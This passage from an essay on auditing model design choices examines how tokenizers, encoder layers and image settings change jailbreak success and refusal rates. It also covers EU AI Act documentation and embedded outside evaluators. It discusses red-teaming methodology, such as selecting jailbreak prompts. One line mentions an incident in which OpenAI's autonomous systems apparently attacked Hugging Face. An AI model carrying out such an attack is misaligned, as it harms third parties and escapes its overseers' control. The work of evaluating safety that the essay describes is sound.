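Releasing the winning checkpoint is reasonable if the developer reports the 17%. Concluding that the design is safer and making it the new default would be a mistake, because the next model built that way would be back at 20%. The developer can discover this only through more training runs, not from a fresh test set.

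Chang and colleagues guarded against the same bias when they picked the jailbreak prompts that worked best on each model. They chose the prompts using half of the model's responses and measured the prompts' success on the other half. New requests are better for choosing between variants than new responses to the old requests, because a variant may happen to do well on the original requests.

The fresh set also works only once, because a developer who dislikes the result and then tests the runner-up on the same requests is using those requests for selection too.

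### When safety costs performance

In the third row of the first table, the alternative lowers attack success by about 8 points but scores 3 points lower on capability. Before accepting that loss, the developer should check whether safety training, which had a large effect in Lee and colleagues' experiments, can achieve the same reduction with less loss of capability.

The comparison is fair only if both variants get the same extra safety training. If the 8-point gap closes, the developer can keep the more capable default. If both improve but the gap remains, the safer design has an advantage that this training does not replace, and the developer has to decide whether the added safety justifies losing 3 points of capability. That depends on which ability suffers. A 3-point loss in reading small print matters far more in a tool for scanning invoices than in one that describes holiday photographs.

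### Remedies and what they cost

Changing the default is the most lasting remedy, because every later model that copies the design benefits. It suits choices that are hard to alter after training, such as the projector or the tokenizer. It requires retraining and a new search for jailbreaks.

For settings that operators can change, such as a tile limit, the developer can instead train refusals across several configurations. Layer-wise preference training does this for encoder layers, though only one layer at a time so far. The number of combinations grows quickly. For example, three tile limits, two resampling filters and two levels of numerical precision make 12. Picking a combination at random for each training example keeps the training compute about the same, but each combination gets only a twelfth of the examples. That may be too few to teach refusals in every configuration.

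Locking the configuration takes almost no effort. The developer keeps the image limits, filter, tokenizer file, precision and library versions that were used in the safety tests. This works for a company that hosts its own model, but not for open weights, which anyone can run with other settings. Locking also leaves any weakness in the configuration in place.

Locked settings still change eventually, for example when a security update replaces the image library, so the developer also needs a quick retest. If a change in settings alters 10% of decisions, equally in both directions, 500 requests give a 90% interval of ±2.3 points, which is narrow enough for a 3-point margin.

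Some changes will turn out to be harmless. Zhang and colleagues ran the same Gemma-3-12B weights on Amazon's Bedrock service and on their own machines. Refusal rates on the two setups differed by 1 to 3 percentage points, and a blank image raised refusals by 7 points on both. But with 100 requests per condition, the team could only rule out differences larger than 10 points in every condition, so even this result would not have passed a test that required ruling out differences larger than 3 points.

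Most developers should lock the configuration and retest after every change, since both take little work. Training across configurations is worth the extra work when operators will change the settings. A new default is worth adopting when several runs of each design show a clear difference.

### The case for testing only the shipped model

A developer could argue that comparing the released model with discarded variants is a distraction, because users only interact with the released one. Testing that model directly measures the combined effect of every design choice, including those nobody thought to list. An audit covers a few choices and measures only the differences between variants, so it can find a variant that is safer than the default but still too dangerous to release. The developer could instead use the audit's compute to find jailbreaks in the released model.

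This is right about the release decision. An audit of design choices cannot replace a thorough test of the released model, and a developer who can do only one should test the model.

The objection is also strong at frontier scale. Comparing two tokenizers with four runs each would take about 120,000 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, based on the pretraining compute that Chang and colleagues cite. That model is small by current standards, and a leading commercial model would need far more. Auditors would therefore have to work with small models, and their findings may not carry over to larger ones. In TokSuite, the drop in accuracy from English typing errors shrank by more than half between the smallest model and the largest. Chang and colleagues' main result varied less with model size. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between two models' failures by 0.204 at 150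 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, but these sizes are all small and cover a narrow range.

A developer can check whether an effect shrinks as models grow by running the audit at three sizes. If the gap in attack success between two designs falls from 12 points to 8 and then 4, training a full-size pair to compare them is probably not worth the cost. If the gap stays near 10 points, it might be.

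Testing only the shipped model is less useful once a setting changes. A model tested with up to 12 tiles per image may behave differently when an operator lowers the limit to 6 to save money. An audit would already have shown whether that setting affects refusals, and so whether the change needs a full safety test or a short one.

A test that finds a 20% attack success rate doesn't show whether the encoder layer contributed to it, so the developer has no reason to drop the layer from the next model. Design choices can last much longer than any one checkpoint. For example, Meta reused GPT-2's tokenizer for OPT.

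Developers also make claims that go beyond one checkpoint, such as that a new training method makes models safer. They need repeated training runs to support such a claim, however carefully they test each model.

Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models, makes a related argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that a company may use a model internally long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. These are good reasons to examine earlier checkpoints of the same model, but weaker reasons to audit designs the developer rejected, since a variant that nobody uses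 can't cause an incident.

### Reporting results across all reasonable choices

Auditors also make choices, such as which judge to use and what counts as a refusal. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of such choices and reports all the results.

Bachu and colleagues' encoder-layer study shows why this helps. Two judges each labelled the same two test sets, which gives four analyses. The conclusion about early layers reverses when the judge changes but not when the test set changes, so a reader who sees all four results can tell that the disagreement is between the judges.

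A larger version might use every combination of two judges, two definitions of refusal and three sets of requests, for 12 analyses. The developer can apply the judges and definitions to stored responses, so only the extra requests need new output from the models. Suppose the alternative is safer in 10 of the 12 analyses, with a median advantage of 6 points, and both exceptions come from requests written as fiction. The developer then knows to look more closely at those requests before switching.

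The same approach works for design choices. Reporting the effect of tiles separately for each projector and encoder layer shows interactions that a single average would hide.

Ten results out of 12 are much weaker evidence than ten independent experiments, because the analyses reuse the same models and many of the same responses. The count also depends on which options are on the list. For example, adding three more judges that resemble the first would let that judge's errors dominate. The developer should write the list in advance, base the decision on the measure chosen beforehand, and use the full set of results to see how easily the decision would change.

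### What the EU requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" (*Annex XI*). It does not require them to describe the alternatives they rejected or how safely those alternatives behaved. A provider could probably comply by stating truthfully that its tokenizer came from an earlier model.

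These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to help them comply. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a summary by the law firm Crowell.

The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* has a field for the key design specifications, with their rationale and assumptions, and recommends about 20 words for the model's architecture. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, companies that sign keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The EU's AI Office sees its part of the form only if it asks, and must then keep it confidential. The chapter encourages companies to consider publishing the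 information but doesn't require it. It also exempts most free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, so a widely copied open design may have no such record.

The Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is stricter for the most capable models. It recognises that risk assessment should cover the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as the company can reasonably foresee them, which seems to include image settings. It also requires outside evaluation, except for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, models are compared on benchmark performance and on characteristics such as architecture. If those benchmarks mainly measure capability, underspecification undermines the inference that models similar in these respects are similarly safe, and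 the two Llama models in Wang and colleagues' data are a counterexample.

For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the AI Act also requires a record of decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions (*Annex 4*), which is closer to what an audit produces.

A useful internal record would go beyond all of these. For each default, it would state where the setting came from, which alternatives the developer tried, how many runs each had, and the results of every run, including the bad ones. It would also list the software versions. The developer could keep the weights of discarded variants as well, since they take little storage. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 16 variants would fit on an ordinary laptop.

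### What outside evaluators can see

System cards, the safety reports companies publish with new models, sometimes list which early versions outsiders tested. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes several. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, examined two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. These were earlier versions of the released models, so tests on them reveal little about a different encoder or tokenizer.

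In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Such access could plausibly include records of discarded variants, but publishing those records would be harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, and a table showing which projector works best is that kind of information.

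OpenAI gives evaluators narrower access. Under the company's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research gets selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, while METR's first assessment covers checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Checkpoints from one run show how behaviour changed during training, but they normally share one architecture.

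Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more, so they could request a discarded variant, and they will report publicly what OpenAI granted or declined. But they cannot publish results about internal-only models, and a discarded variant would normally be one. Those findings would go only to OpenAI and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

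Evaluators may also struggle to learn why a company chose a default, because the reason may exist only in engineers' memories or old messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.
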